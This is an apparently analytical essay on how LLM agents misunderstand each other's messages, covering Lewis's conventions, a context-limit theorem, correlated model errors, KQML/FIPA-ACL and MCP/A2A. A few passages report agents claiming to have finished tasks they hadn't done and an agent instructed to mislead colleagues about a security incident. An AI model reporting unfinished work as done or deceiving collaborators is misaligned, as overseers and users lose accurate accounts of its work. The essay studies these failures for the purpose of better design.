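Today's agent protocols leave much of this problem unsolved. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) distinguishes a communication layer, which delivers signals, a syntactic layer, which provides common formats, and a semantic layer, in which the parties establish that they mean the same thing. In the paper's example, current protocols can deliver and parse the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield", but they don't require the receiver to ask which Springfield is meant.

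Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a way to test whether agents use a term the same way. They give agents the same observable events and compare how each applies the term. If the agents disagree rarely enough, the term is certified, and they then reason only with certified terms. Retesting catches terms whose use has drifted. The method cut disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations, but by only 51% in a content moderation task with language models that had received extra training.

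### Lewis's lanterns

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how an arbitrary signal can acquire a meaning. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone retell his example from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere has to organise the defence, but he can see only the lanterns that the sexton hangs in the belfry.

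| | Revere takes one lantern to mean land, two to mean sea | Revere takes one to mean sea, two to mean land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | Right defence | Wrong defence |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | Wrong defence | Right defence |

Either code works if both men use it. Lewis calls this a coordination problem, and a convention is a regular way of solving a recurring one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his conditions. Everyone in the group follows the regularity, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. They would also have preferred some alternative if the others had followed that instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

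Two models can use a word in the same way without meeting these conditions. Lepore and Stone distinguish convention from cases where behaviour matches because the same mechanism produces it, as probably happens when honeybees dance to show each other where nectar is. A worker takes "archive" to mean "move to storage" because its training led it to, whatever this particular planner means by the word. The people who wrote the training text followed conventions, and the models learned the resulting patterns of use.

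The difference matters when the code changes. Someone who follows a convention would change codes after learning that the other party uses a different one. If two agents use the same code only because they share a mechanism, a developer who replaces the worker's model can end the match without either agent noticing. Unlike bees, though, models will usually adopt a definition that appears in their context. Agents can therefore have something close to a convention in Lewis's sense, but only if somebody writes it down for both of them.

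Tyler Burge does not accept conditions as strict as Lewis's. The encyclopedia describes his example of an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language. Burge thinks they still speak by convention, and on his view the models' vocabulary might be conventional too. The agents would still have no way to discover that their codes differ.

The lantern example also shows that sharing a code is different from sharing knowledge of the situation. Revere knows the code before the British move, but he learns where they are because the sexton's signal depends on the facts. If the sexton hung one lantern every night regardless, Revere would understand the signal and learn nothing from it. Training gives the planner and the worker a code, but the planner's sentence is the same whether or not a legal hold exists, so the worker can't learn from it whether there is one.

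Even when both agents know a fact, they may still misunderstand each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* points out that people can all know something without knowing whether the others know it. Suppose the planner and the worker have both read the lawyers' email, but the worker doesn't know whether the planner has. When the planner writes "archive the old customer records", the worker can't tell whether the planner has forgotten the hold or has heard that the lawyers lifted it.

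### What plain language gives agents

One argument for using English is that models already agree on much of its meaning without developers having to define it. The 19 models that put numbers on words like "likely" ranked them in the same order as people do, and the five receivers tested by Yang and colleagues picked the intended task about 96% of the time. Models have also learned the conventions of common kinds of instructions. Bug reports, recipes and handover notes each have parts with familiar purposes, so a coding agent that reads "steps to reproduce" will follow the steps to see the fault, even though no developer has defined the phrase for it.

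Agents can also use English for messages that nobody foresaw. The planner could write "leave out the customers the lawyers flagged on Tuesday, unless the account is a duplicate". Probably nobody has written that sentence before, but a worker can read it because its meaning comes from familiar words and the way they combine. A designer of fixed messages would have had to include a field for each of those conditions in advance.

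*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts earlier agents, which declared their intent in formal languages, with today's agents, which infer a sender's intent from the dialogue. An inference can be wrong, as a declaration could, and it can also differ from one receiver to the next.

People can read the messages too. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper about manufacturing, contrasts natural language with the numeric signals that some agents learn to send each other. A supervisor can read natural language without decoding it. Readable messages also let the Berkeley annotators diagnose failures from traces. However, a message shows only what the sender wrote, and a supervisor may interpret it as the sender does while the receiver interprets it differently.

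### What the case against rests on

Zhou and colleagues think agents should stop using human language by default. They ran no experiments of their own and rely on mathematical arguments and other people's findings, which differ in strength.

| Claim | Support | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| A receiver can't recover the sender's internal state from a sentence | Argument: many states produce the same words | Sound, but the receiver may not need the state |
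| Errors build up over many rounds | A formula that adds up each round's error | The total would grow even if no round were worse than the last |
| Models have no stable sense of role | Argument from next-token training | Largely leaves out post-training |
| Agents report work they haven't done | Observed in traces by Cemri and colleagues, and in reports on AutoGPT | Real, but a different medium wouldn't obviously prevent it |
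| Agents that exchange internal states would coordinate better | None yet | Untested |

The formula measures error as the distance between the sender's state and the receiver's reconstruction of it. This distance has a clear meaning only if both lie in the same mathematical space, and models from different developers generally don't share one.

The AutoGPT reports, which include a blog post and a GitHub issue, describe a single agent that said it had finished tasks it hadn't carried out. The mismatch was between one agent's words and its actions, so the reports are weak evidence about what is lost in messages between agents. There is much better evidence that models interpret the same prompt differently, including the misreading rates measured since then.

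The untested proposal may be the most interesting part of the paper. The planner's internal state depends on everything in its context, including the lawyers' email, so a message made from that state might include information about the legal hold even if the planner would have left it out of a written message. But people couldn't read such messages, and Zhou and colleagues leave open how to keep the exchange readable.

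### What differs after pretraining

Models that learned from similar text may still have quite different post-training, which affects how literally a model takes an instruction and when it asks for clarification. Post-training also weakens the claim about roles, because developers train chat models on conversations that mark who is speaking. But another agent's message often reaches the model in the place meant for a user's request or a tool's result, so a worker may treat a planner's guess as a user's order.

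An agent's system prompt can replace a word's common meaning with a local one. Suppose the retailer's database team has told the worker that "archive" means "export to a file, then purge". The planner can't see this instruction and asks the worker to archive the records, using the word in its ordinary sense. The worker exports and purges them, even though both agents know the ordinary sense.

Even two copies of one model with the same system prompt can misunderstand each other if only one of them has read the lawyers' email.

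### Two situations, one message

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, a preprint from the company Tote AI, gives a theorem on when missing context makes success impossible to guarantee. An agent can always act correctly if and only if, for every context it could have, at least one action is correct in all the situations consistent with that context.

An agent that sees the same thing in two worlds will act the same way in both, so its action has to be valid in both. Conversely, if there is always an action that is valid in all the worlds that look the same to the agent, the agent can choose it.

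Suppose the retailer's worker can see a list of 300 disputed accounts but not whether a legal hold covers them. A hold is as likely as not, and the planner's message is the same either way.

| Worker's action | A hold exists | No hold exists |
|---|---|---|
| Move all 40,000 records | Wrong: breaks the hold | Right |
| Leave out the 300 | Right | Wrong: the manager wanted them all moved before the bill |

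No action is right in both columns. If the worker moves everything with probability *q*, its chance of success is

½ × (1 − *q*) + ½ × *q* = ½

whatever *q* is. A better model, a longer chain of reasoning or a better guess at the planner's style leaves the result at 50%. With *k* worlds that look alike and need different actions, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*.

The problem is easy to see when the odds are even, but it can be hard to notice at real odds. If only 2% of such jobs involve a hold, a worker that always moves everything will succeed 98% of the time while breaking every hold.

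The limit disappears if the message depends on the facts. One bit, hold or no hold, is enough to distinguish the two cases. If the worker didn't have the list, it would also need to know which 300 of the 40,000 accounts to leave out. The message could identify them in about 2,500 bits or give the location of a file that lists them. A tool can help in the same way, since a database query that returns a legal flag gives the worker a new observation.

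Sometimes a cautious action is acceptable whatever the facts turn out to be. If the manager would accept leaving the 300 accounts until next month, the worker can do that without knowing about the hold. A planner that states how much delay is acceptable may therefore help the worker even when the planner has forgotten the lawyers' email.

Heng also proves that agents who only talk among themselves can't learn anything beyond what their combined observations contained at the start. In the retailer's case, the planner has read the email, so the team has the fact and the worker could get it by asking. Heng classes such a failure as a protocol failure, not an impossibility. If no agent had read the email, no debate, reviewer or vote could supply the fact.

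Heng acknowledges that similar ideas are familiar from reinforcement learning and distributed computing. The theorem is mainly useful for agent messages because it sets a standard that is easier to meet than the one set by Zhou and colleagues. A message only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, so the planner can leave out nearly everything in its context as long as it mentions the hold.

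### Forty logs with a hidden entry

Heng tested the theorem on 40 logs, each recording 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had to name the current version. With the whole log visible, it got all 40 right. Heng then hid the last entry, which left three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 right on average.

| Set-up with the last entry hidden | Correct answers |
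|---|---|
| One model at low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that can't show the hidden entry | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can show it | 40 of 40 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

Heng built the logs to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the scores near 13 were inevitable. The more informative results are that one sentence restored a perfect score, and that the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the entry was hidden. The model evidently detected that something was missing, but nothing in the planner's one-line message would indicate that to the worker.

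Weaker models may guess unevenly. In a repeat with 80 new logs, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6 right, while random guessing would have gotten about 27. In 76 cases it named the version that was current before the hidden entry, as if that entry had changed nothing. A worker with the same habit would assume there is no hold.

Agents don't always use the information they have. In another of Heng's experiments, teams had a shared limit of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials without a live count and in four of five with one. They stayed within it in every trial only when the software refused the twenty-first run. Five trials per version is very few, but the results suggest that locking the 300 records would work better than only telling every agent about them.

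### Why a second agent misses the same mistake

In Lewis's lantern example, two agents that both take one lantern to mean "sea" coordinate perfectly with each other. Their mistake shows only when someone compares their reading with what the sexton meant. Likewise, if the manager says "archive" and both the planner and the worker wrongly take it to mean "copy and delete", the worker can repeat the task back in full and the planner will confirm it.

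A check by a second agent therefore helps only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose each agent misreads 5% of the manager's instructions, and each instruction has three equally likely misreadings. If the agents' mistakes are independent, both make the same one on about one instruction in 1,200. Now suppose that when one agent misreads an instruction, the other also misreads it half the time, and that when both misread it, they choose the same wrong reading 87% of the time. They then make the same mistake on about one instruction in 46.

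Most of these figures are invented, but the 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The questions tested legal knowledge, so the rate of shared errors could be quite different for misread instructions.

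Shared errors persist in better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, especially among instruction-tuned models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

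The closest evidence on messages comes from *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models understand their teammates. Copies of one model misread a teammate together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. This was partly because some cases were hard for every model. The rest of the effect was specific to the model, and it was absent in GPT-5.4-mini but substantial in Claude Opus 5.5. Four different Claude models were less accurate than copies of Opus, but they misread a teammate together less often, in 7.5% of cases compared with 9.0%.

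Similar training therefore makes agents less likely to misunderstand each other, but also less likely to catch each other's misreadings of what a person wanted. The certification scheme of Schoenegger and colleagues will miss misreadings that the agents share if it compares agents only with each other, since two agents that both take "archive" to mean "delete" would pass. Comparing their use of the word with the manager's would expose the mistake.

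## What did the earlier agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL try to fix?

English has no specification that a developer could use to check an agent's use of "archive". Two agent communication languages of the 1990s tried to supply one for at least part of each message. These are formal languages that fix the types and meanings of messages between software agents. Researchers funded by ARPA, the US defence research agency, designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) in the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva association of companies and universities, followed with FIPA-ACL, which became a FIPA standard in December 2002. The agents of that time were expert systems, databases and planning programs from different groups, and they couldn't read English and had no other language in common.

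### Telling, asking and ordering

Both languages start from speech-act theory. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use sentences to act as well as to describe. Someone who says "I promise to pay" makes a promise by saying so. John Searle developed the idea in *Speech Acts* (1969), where he separated the content of an utterance from its force, the kind of act the speaker performs with it. The same content can have several forces:

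| Act | The planner's message to the worker | Who has to do something |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | The 300 records are on legal hold. | Nobody yet |
| Asking | Are the 300 records on legal hold? | The worker has to answer |
| Ordering | Put the 300 records on legal hold. | The worker has to change the records |

Austin also distinguished the act from its effects. A planner that orders a worker to keep some records has given the order even if the worker deletes them. The theory appeals to software designers because it treats messages as actions like any others. Traum, writing about conversational agents, explains that these actions mostly change the participants' mental states. An agent can therefore plan its messages the same way it plans its other actions.

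### KQML's envelope

Agents of the early 1990s stored their knowledge in several incompatible notations, and many researchers thought it too early to choose one. KQML's designers therefore let agents write the content of a message in any notation and standardised the information sent with it. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, in *KQML*, divide the language into three layers. The content layer holds the message itself. The message layer holds the performative, which is the label for the speech act, and may also describe the content. The communication layer names the sender and receiver and gives the message an identifier.

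A query in KQML looks like this (the example is invented):

```
(ask-one
  :content (status customer-4471 ?status)
  :receiver records-server
  :language KIF
  :ontology retailer-records)
```

The performative `ask-one` requests a single answer, and `ask-all` would request every answer. KIF, developed by the same research programme, is a notation for logical statements. The ontology is an agreed, machine-readable list of a subject's terms and the relations between them, so here it should define "status". KQML reserved about two dozen performatives. Developers could support only one or two or add new ones, but they had to implement any reserved one they used in the standard way. KQML software ignored the content except to find where it began and ended, so it could deliver messages whose content it couldn't interpret.

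KQML also had facilitators, agents that help other agents find each other. In Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, agent A wants to know whether a statement is true, and agent B may know the answer. A can ask the facilitator for help in four ways:

| Performative | What the facilitator does |
|---|---|
| `subscribe` | Watches for the statement and tells A if B reports that it is true |
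| `broker` | Puts the question to B and passes the answer back to A |
| `recruit` | Passes the question to B, which answers A directly |
| `recommend` | Gives A the name of B, and A does the rest |

A broker could have helped Shekkizhar and colleagues' lead agents, which often messaged no one unless the task named the right peer. An agent can send a broker a question without knowing who holds the answer, but it still has to ask. With a subscription, it receives new information without asking. If the retailer's developer had subscribed the worker to all new legal holds, the worker would have learned of the hold even though the planner forgot to mention it.

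KQML's weakness was that its performatives lacked precise definitions. Finin and colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that they had described them only informally, in English. They sketched a model in which each agent has a store of beliefs and a store of goals. In this model, `tell` asserts that a sentence is in the sender's belief store.

In a 1995 paper, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque argued that KQML's English descriptions of its labels were vague and ambiguous, so two developers could implement the same label differently. Some labels weren't performatives. `broadcast`, for example, names something the sender wants the receiver to do, so it's really a request. KQML also had no label for making a commitment, as a worker does when it accepts a job.

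Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin responded with formal definitions that tied each performative to the agents' states. But their 1997 revision of the language, *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*, significantly changed which performatives were reserved and what they meant. An agent built to the old description and one built to the new could therefore exchange well-formed messages but interpret the performatives differently.

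### FIPA's acts and protocols

FIPA kept the envelope and tried to repair the definitions. A message has 13 fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Type of act | `performative` |
| Participants | `sender`, `receiver`, `reply-to` |
| Content | `content` |
| Description of the content | `language`, `encoding`, `ontology` |
| Control of the conversation | `protocol`, `conversation-id`, `reply-with`, `in-reply-to`, `reply-by` |

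FIPA's message specification (2002) requires only the performative, though FIPA expected most messages to also have a sender, a receiver and content.

The companion library by FIPA (2002) defines 22 communicative acts, its term for speech acts between agents, built from four simple ones: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm. It includes the commitments that Cohen and Levesque had found missing from KQML. An agent that sends `agree`, for example, informs the other agent that it intends to do the action once a stated condition holds.

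The definitions draw distinctions that are easily blurred in English. Suppose the planner reads the lawyers' email after it has sent its request, and writes "never mind about the archive job". FIPA's `cancel` means only that the planner no longer intends the worker to do the job, not that it wants the worker to stop. To stop a job already under way, the planner has to send a new request.

FIPA also distinguishes two ways of passing on someone else's statement. In strong proxying, an agent must believe the statement it relays. In weak proxying, it reports only that the original sender wanted the receiver to be informed. Ma and colleagues' agents lost this distinction when they turned one finance manager's inclination into the company's decision.

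Acts alone don't make a conversation. FIPA therefore published interaction protocols, which fix the messages that may follow each other, and warned that doing without one was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". The best known is the contract net, which Reid Smith had devised around 1980 for sharing out work between computers:

1. A manager sends several agents a call for proposals (`cfp`) that describes a job and any conditions.
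2. Each agent replies with a `propose`, which states its terms, or a `refuse`.
3. The manager sends an `accept-proposal` to the agent or agents it chooses and a `reject-proposal` to the others.
4. A chosen agent does the job and reports the result with an `inform`, or reports a `failure`.

In FIPA's fruit market example, one agent asks another for an offer on 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, and the other proposes to sell them for $5.

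In a contract net, a program can work out which replies are outstanding without understanding the content, so it would have been easy to catch lead agents that submitted their work before their peers had replied. But the protocol has no step at which a bidder shows how it has understood the job, so an agent that has misread the description can bid, win and report success.

### The planner's message as a FIPA request

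The planner wrote to the worker, "Archive the old customer records soon; they are probably no longer needed." As a FIPA-ACL message, the first half might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name planner)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name worker))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name worker)
       (archive (all ?r (old-customer-record ?r)))))"
  :language fipa-sl
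  :ontology retailer-records
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id planner-0417
  :reply-with archive-1
  :reply-by 20261031T180000000)
```

FIPA-SL is FIPA's logical notation for message content, and `all ?r` picks out every record that counts as old. The worker no longer has to guess whether the planner is giving an order, making a suggestion or thinking aloud. The `protocol` field specifies that the worker should answer with an agreement or a refusal, and `reply-by` sets the deadline for that answer. The `ontology` field identifies where to look up "archive" and "old-customer-record".

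The content of the message is hardly clearer than before. If the ontology has no precise entry for "archive", the word still has the same three readings as in English. FIPA leaves the interpretation of the content to the receiver, and its message specification warns that an expression may refer to different things for the sender and the receiver. For example, the receiver could take "the old customer records" to mean different records than the sender meant.

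The message no longer includes "soon." The `reply-by` field sets a deadline only for the next message, so a worker could agree at 17:00 on 31 October and move the records in December without breaking any rule of the format. The planner would have to write the deadline for the job into the content.

The second half of the sentence is a separate act, because the planner asserts something there. FIPA's logic can express "probably" with the formula Uᵢφ, which means that agent *i* isn't sure of a statement φ but thinks it more likely than not. The planner could therefore inform the worker that it thinks the records are probably no longer needed. This distinguishes thinking something probable from believing it, but treats a 51% chance and a 95% chance the same.

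If the worker can't process a message, it can reply `not-understood`, the one act that every FIPA-compliant agent has to support. The planner then knows that the worker has done nothing. This reply helps when the worker doesn't know the ontology or didn't expect a request. But a worker whose ontology has the wrong definition of "archive" has no reason to send it. An `agree` reply doesn't help much either, because it repeats the planner's own description of the action.

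### What "inform" means

FIPA gives each act a feasibility precondition, which has to hold before an agent can properly perform the act, and a rational effect, which is what the agent hopes to achieve. For agent *i* informing agent *j* that φ, they are:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | Any statement that is true or false |
| Bᵢφ | Agent *i* believes φ |
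| Bifⱼφ | Agent *j* believes φ or believes that φ is false |
| Uifⱼφ | Agent *j* is unsure but leans towards φ, or leans towards its being false |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |

The sender must believe φ and must not already believe that the receiver has a view on it. The sender wants the receiver to end up believing φ.

Let φ be "the lawyers have put these 300 records on hold". The planner has read the email, so it believes φ. It has no reason to think the worker has heard of the hold. Both parts of the precondition are met, so the planner may inform the worker.

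If the planner already has a belief about the worker's view, it should use another act. When it thinks the worker suspects there is a hold, it should `confirm` the hold. When it thinks the worker wrongly believes or suspects that the lawyers have released the records, it should `disconfirm` that. FIPA built a simple theory of mind into the choice of label. The planner doesn't have to find out what the worker knows, but it has to act on what it already believes about the worker's view.

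None of this requires the planner to mention the hold. In FIPA's model, an agent sends an `inform` when it intends the receiver to believe something. A planner that never forms the intention to tell the worker about the hold can follow every definition while the worker moves the held records.

The intended effect isn't guaranteed either. On receiving an `inform`, the worker may conclude only that the planner believes φ and wants the worker to believe it too. Whether the worker then believes φ depends on how far it trusts the planner. FIPA assumes that the planner is sincere. A footnote excludes agents that deceive, for example to protect confidential information, so the specification would not have covered the lead agent that had orders to mislead its colleagues about a security incident.

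### Can an outsider check what an agent believes?

A standard is useful only if someone can test whether a product meets it. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could tell if an agent was using a language according to its definitions. A short program can check the form of a message, but checking that an `inform` message fits FIPA's definition requires knowing whether the sender believed what it said.

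Suppose a worker sends "the records have moved" one hour after each request, whether or not they have. It may be insincere, or it may sincerely believe that every job takes an hour. The messages are the same in both cases, and even someone with the source code would have to decide what in the program counts as a belief.

FIPA made this decision harder because it wanted to keep the standard open. It said that its model didn't prescribe how to build an agent, and that a goal might be an explicit entry in memory or implicit in the assumptions of a simple Java program. This let ordinary software take part, but if a belief can be implicit anywhere in a program, an inspector doesn't know where to look for it. FIPA acknowledged in the same document that it hadn't solved conformance testing and left it for later work.

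FIPA's definitions were also inconsistent in places. In the main entry for `request`, the sender must not already believe that the receiver intends to do the action. In the annex, the sender must believe that the receiver does not have the action as a goal, which is a stronger condition. A planner that doesn't know the worker's plans may send a request under the first definition but not the second, and FIPA requires agents to conform to both.

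One response is to define the meaning of messages by things that can be checked in an agent. Wooldridge, in *Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language*, used techniques from the theory of reactive systems, programs that run continuously and respond to events, to write such definitions and showed that a simple agent system followed them. Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) worked with AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each agent has a list of beliefs. There, "the worker believes φ" means that φ is on the list or follows from it, so a developer can check. But this definition covers only agents written in AgentSpeak, whereas KQML and FIPA-ACL were supposed to connect agents of every kind.

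### Commitments instead of beliefs

Munindar Singh made the same complaint as Wooldridge in 1998 and drew a more radical conclusion. He thought that the meaning of a message should be public, as the meaning of a contract is, and that it should consist of the commitments the message creates between agents. A commitment has a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, to whom it is owed, and a condition that the debtor has to bring about or answer for:

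C(debtor, creditor, condition)

If the worker agrees to move 39,700 records by 31 October, the message creates the commitment C(worker, planner, 39,700 records moved by 31 October). An auditor with the message log and database access can check on 1 November whether the worker has met it, without knowing what the worker believed. If the worker informs the planner that the move is complete, the worker becomes answerable for the truth of that statement. A contract-net bid is a conditional commitment to do the job on the stated terms if the manager accepts.

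The two theories judge the same message differently:

| The worker reports that the records have moved | FIPA's definition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| It believes this, but the move failed | Met | Broken |
| It believes the move failed, but the move worked | Broken | Met |

The first row matters more to a company that depends on the records, and the commitment view is more useful there. But the belief view helps an agent decide what to send. An agent that knows the intended effect of each act can choose the one that serves its goal, whereas a list of commitments covers only what the agent will owe afterwards.

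Commitments don't settle what the content means either. If the worker copies the records to a file and deletes the originals, it will report that it kept its commitment to archive them, and the planner will disagree. The auditor can resolve the dispute only with an agreed definition of "archive". Since no message mentioned the hold, nobody committed to respecting it.

### The price of a shared ontology

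Both languages left the definitions of words to ontologies, which took the most work. Finin and colleagues expected many shared ontologies, with separate projects for fields such as planning, biology and medicine. If 20 companies each keep their own ontology, and any two of them may need to talk, somebody has to build and maintain up to 190 translations between pairs. A common ontology reduces this to 20, one for each company, but all 20 companies have to agree on it first.

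Each entry in an ontology takes work to write. For "archive", the retailer would have to decide where a record goes, whether staff can still fetch it, what happens to the live copy, and which records nobody may archive. If the entry rules out records on legal hold, a worker that applies the definition has to check for holds even when the planner forgets to mention them. But someone has to foresee that exception, and the database has to record holds in a form that the worker can query, whereas the retailer's hold exists only in an email.

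Expert systems, which answered questions using hand-written rules, had this problem earlier. Specialists interviewed human experts and turned their knowledge into rules one at a time. *Contemporary Agent Technology* calls this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" the main limit on the practical use of such systems. Building an ontology takes the same sort of labour, and everyone who will use it must also agree on it.

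Adoption stayed limited, and it's hard to say how much of this was due to ontologies. Wooldridge described interoperability, the ability of agents from different makers to work together, as perhaps the biggest single obstacle to industry's use of agents. The languages were meant to remove that obstacle, but developers tended to use them as message formats and leave out the meanings. For example, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a widely used Java platform for building FIPA agents, didn't explicitly take FIPA's definitions into account. Developers had to install the add-on for the software to reject, say, an `inform` whose content was an action rather than a statement. Without such checks, FIPA-ACL gave agents from different makers little more than a shared message format, and their developers still had to write an ontology together.

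### What comes back with language models

Language models learn the ordinary meanings of words in training, which removes much of the work that limited the earlier languages. A developer can define just the terms that have a local meaning, and do it in plain English.

The other problems that the old languages tried to fix remain. Plain text has no performative to mark the speech act, so the receiver has to infer it from the wording. *Contemporary Agent Technology* warns that developers risk re-solving problems that earlier researchers had already worked through. The search for a common standard has also restarted. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* describes overlapping, incompatible protocols, including MCP and A2A, and cites a comparison with the "protocol wars" of early computer networking.

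A language model's beliefs are harder to check than an AgentSpeak agent's, because a developer can read the agent's list of beliefs, while the model's knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights. KQML's `tell` also relied on the receiver having a lasting store for the new fact. A language model has no such store, so a fresh worker on Tuesday won't know about a hold that the planner mentioned on Monday unless the developer has added some form of memory.

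Singh's approach carries over better to language-model agents because it needs only the messages and the facts. Shekkizhar and colleagues used much the same method when they checked agents' claims against the logs, without having to determine what the models believed.

A FIPA agent could not act on a term from an unknown ontology. This limitation was useful because the agent replied `not-understood` and left the records where they were. A language model nearly always finds some interpretation and acts on it. A developer can restore part of the old behaviour with ordinary software that checks the action in each request against a short list of defined terms and returns the message to the planner if the term is missing. This would stop a request to "archive" records if "archive" were undefined, but not if it were defined and the worker misread it.

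## Do fixed message formats and modern agent protocols prevent misunderstanding?

A schema is a fixed set of named fields, with permitted types of value, that a message must fill. Software that checks each request against a list of defined terms enforces a simple schema. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents delegate work to each other, have brought schemas and other fixed formats into wide use. Both protocols make sure that software can deliver and parse a message, and they catch several errors that would go unnoticed in free text, but neither requires the receiver to show how it has understood the task.

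### What MCP and A2A standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names its versions by date. The current version is 2026-07-28. In a November 2026 post, its maintainers planned the next for 30 March 2027. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls this the first stable version ready for production.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the program that runs the model. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of the server's tools and receives a definition of each one, including its name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, which might require a text field called `location`. The model reads the definitions, picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification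 requires every message to use JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for asking another program to run a named procedure.

A2A standardises four objects, which Ghumare (2026) explains for developers in *A2A v1.0*. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw data, links or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, and an artifact is what the task produces. An agent that receives a message either replies directly or opens a task.

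| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | The server lists its tools | The agent publishes a card |
| Envelope | JSON-RPC 2.0 | Messages made of parts, sent over one of three equivalent transports |
| Content of a request | Arguments that fit the tool's schema | Whatever the sender puts in the parts |
| Progress | A result, an error or a request for more input | Nine task states |
| Left as free text | Descriptions of tools and fields, many results and error messages | Descriptions of skills and, usually, the task itself |

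The task states are useful because a program can read them without understanding the messages. Of the nine states, two mean that work is under way (submitted and working), two mean that it has paused (input required and authorisation required), four are final (completed, failed, cancelled and rejected), and one is a placeholder. By default, a call that sends a message does not return until the task has finished or paused. A few lines of code could therefore stop a lead agent from submitting its work while any task is still open.

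The "input required" state also gives a worker a standard way to ask a question, which many worker agents lack. Similarly, when an MCP tool needs more information, such as a GitHub username, the server can return a request for it, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. Both mechanisms depend on an agent or a server detecting that something is missing.

A2A also handles protocol changes more safely than KQML, whose 1997 revision let old and new agents misinterpret each other without raising an error. An A2A client has to state its protocol version with every request, and a server that doesn't support that version returns a named error. Ghumare notes that almost every guide from 2025 is now wrong about individual fields, so these errors are probably common, but they are easy to diagnose.

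### Where free text remains

A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The planner sees the worker's card, a task identifier and the task's states, but not the worker's model, memory, tools or plan. A2A's specification lists opacity among its guiding principles, and it suits companies that want their agents to cooperate without exposing their internal systems. But the planner can't look up what the worker has read, so everything the two agents need to share has to go into the messages.

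A2A does little to shape the content of messages. Ghumare's sample client sends a single text part, "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". "Avoid tolls" could be a strict ban or a preference to ignore if the detour is long. If the receiving agent passes the job on without that condition, the new message is equally valid. "Archive the old customer records soon; they are probably no longer needed" would also be a valid A2A message.

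Finding a suitable agent also depends on free text, because an agent card describes each skill in words and gives examples. A routing agent reads the descriptions and examples, which Ghumare compares to product copy in the case of the examples, to decide where to send work. A vague card can bring an agent the wrong jobs. Even a precise card helps only if agents read it, and lead agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study often ignored a directory that listed exactly the peers they needed.

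The worker itself reports the state "completed". A worker that has copied the records to a file and deleted the originals can mark its task as completed without breaking any rule. The task then accepts no more messages, so a planner that discovers the misreading has to open a new task.

Schemas in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cover more of a message's content, but they check a value's type more easily than its meaning. In the specification's weather examples, one tool returns a sentence that gives the temperature as 72°F. Another has an output field called `temperature`, which must be a number, but the unit, Celsius, is given only in the field's description. If a server put the Fahrenheit value 72 in that field, it would pass the check. A model that read a correct value of 22.5 as Fahrenheit would conclude that a mild day was below freezing.

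Another example in the specification is an error message that gives the current date as 08/08/2025. That date reads the same whether the month or the day comes first, but readers could take the next day's date, in the same format, to mean either 9 August or 8 September.

Tool names can also mislead. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for instance by prefixing the tool's name with an identifier for the server. It advises against relying on the name a server gives itself, because two servers may share one. The retailer could have two tools called `archive`, one that moves records to cheaper storage and one that exports and purges them. A prefix would show the worker which server each tool belongs to, but the worker would still have to learn from the descriptions which one deletes data.

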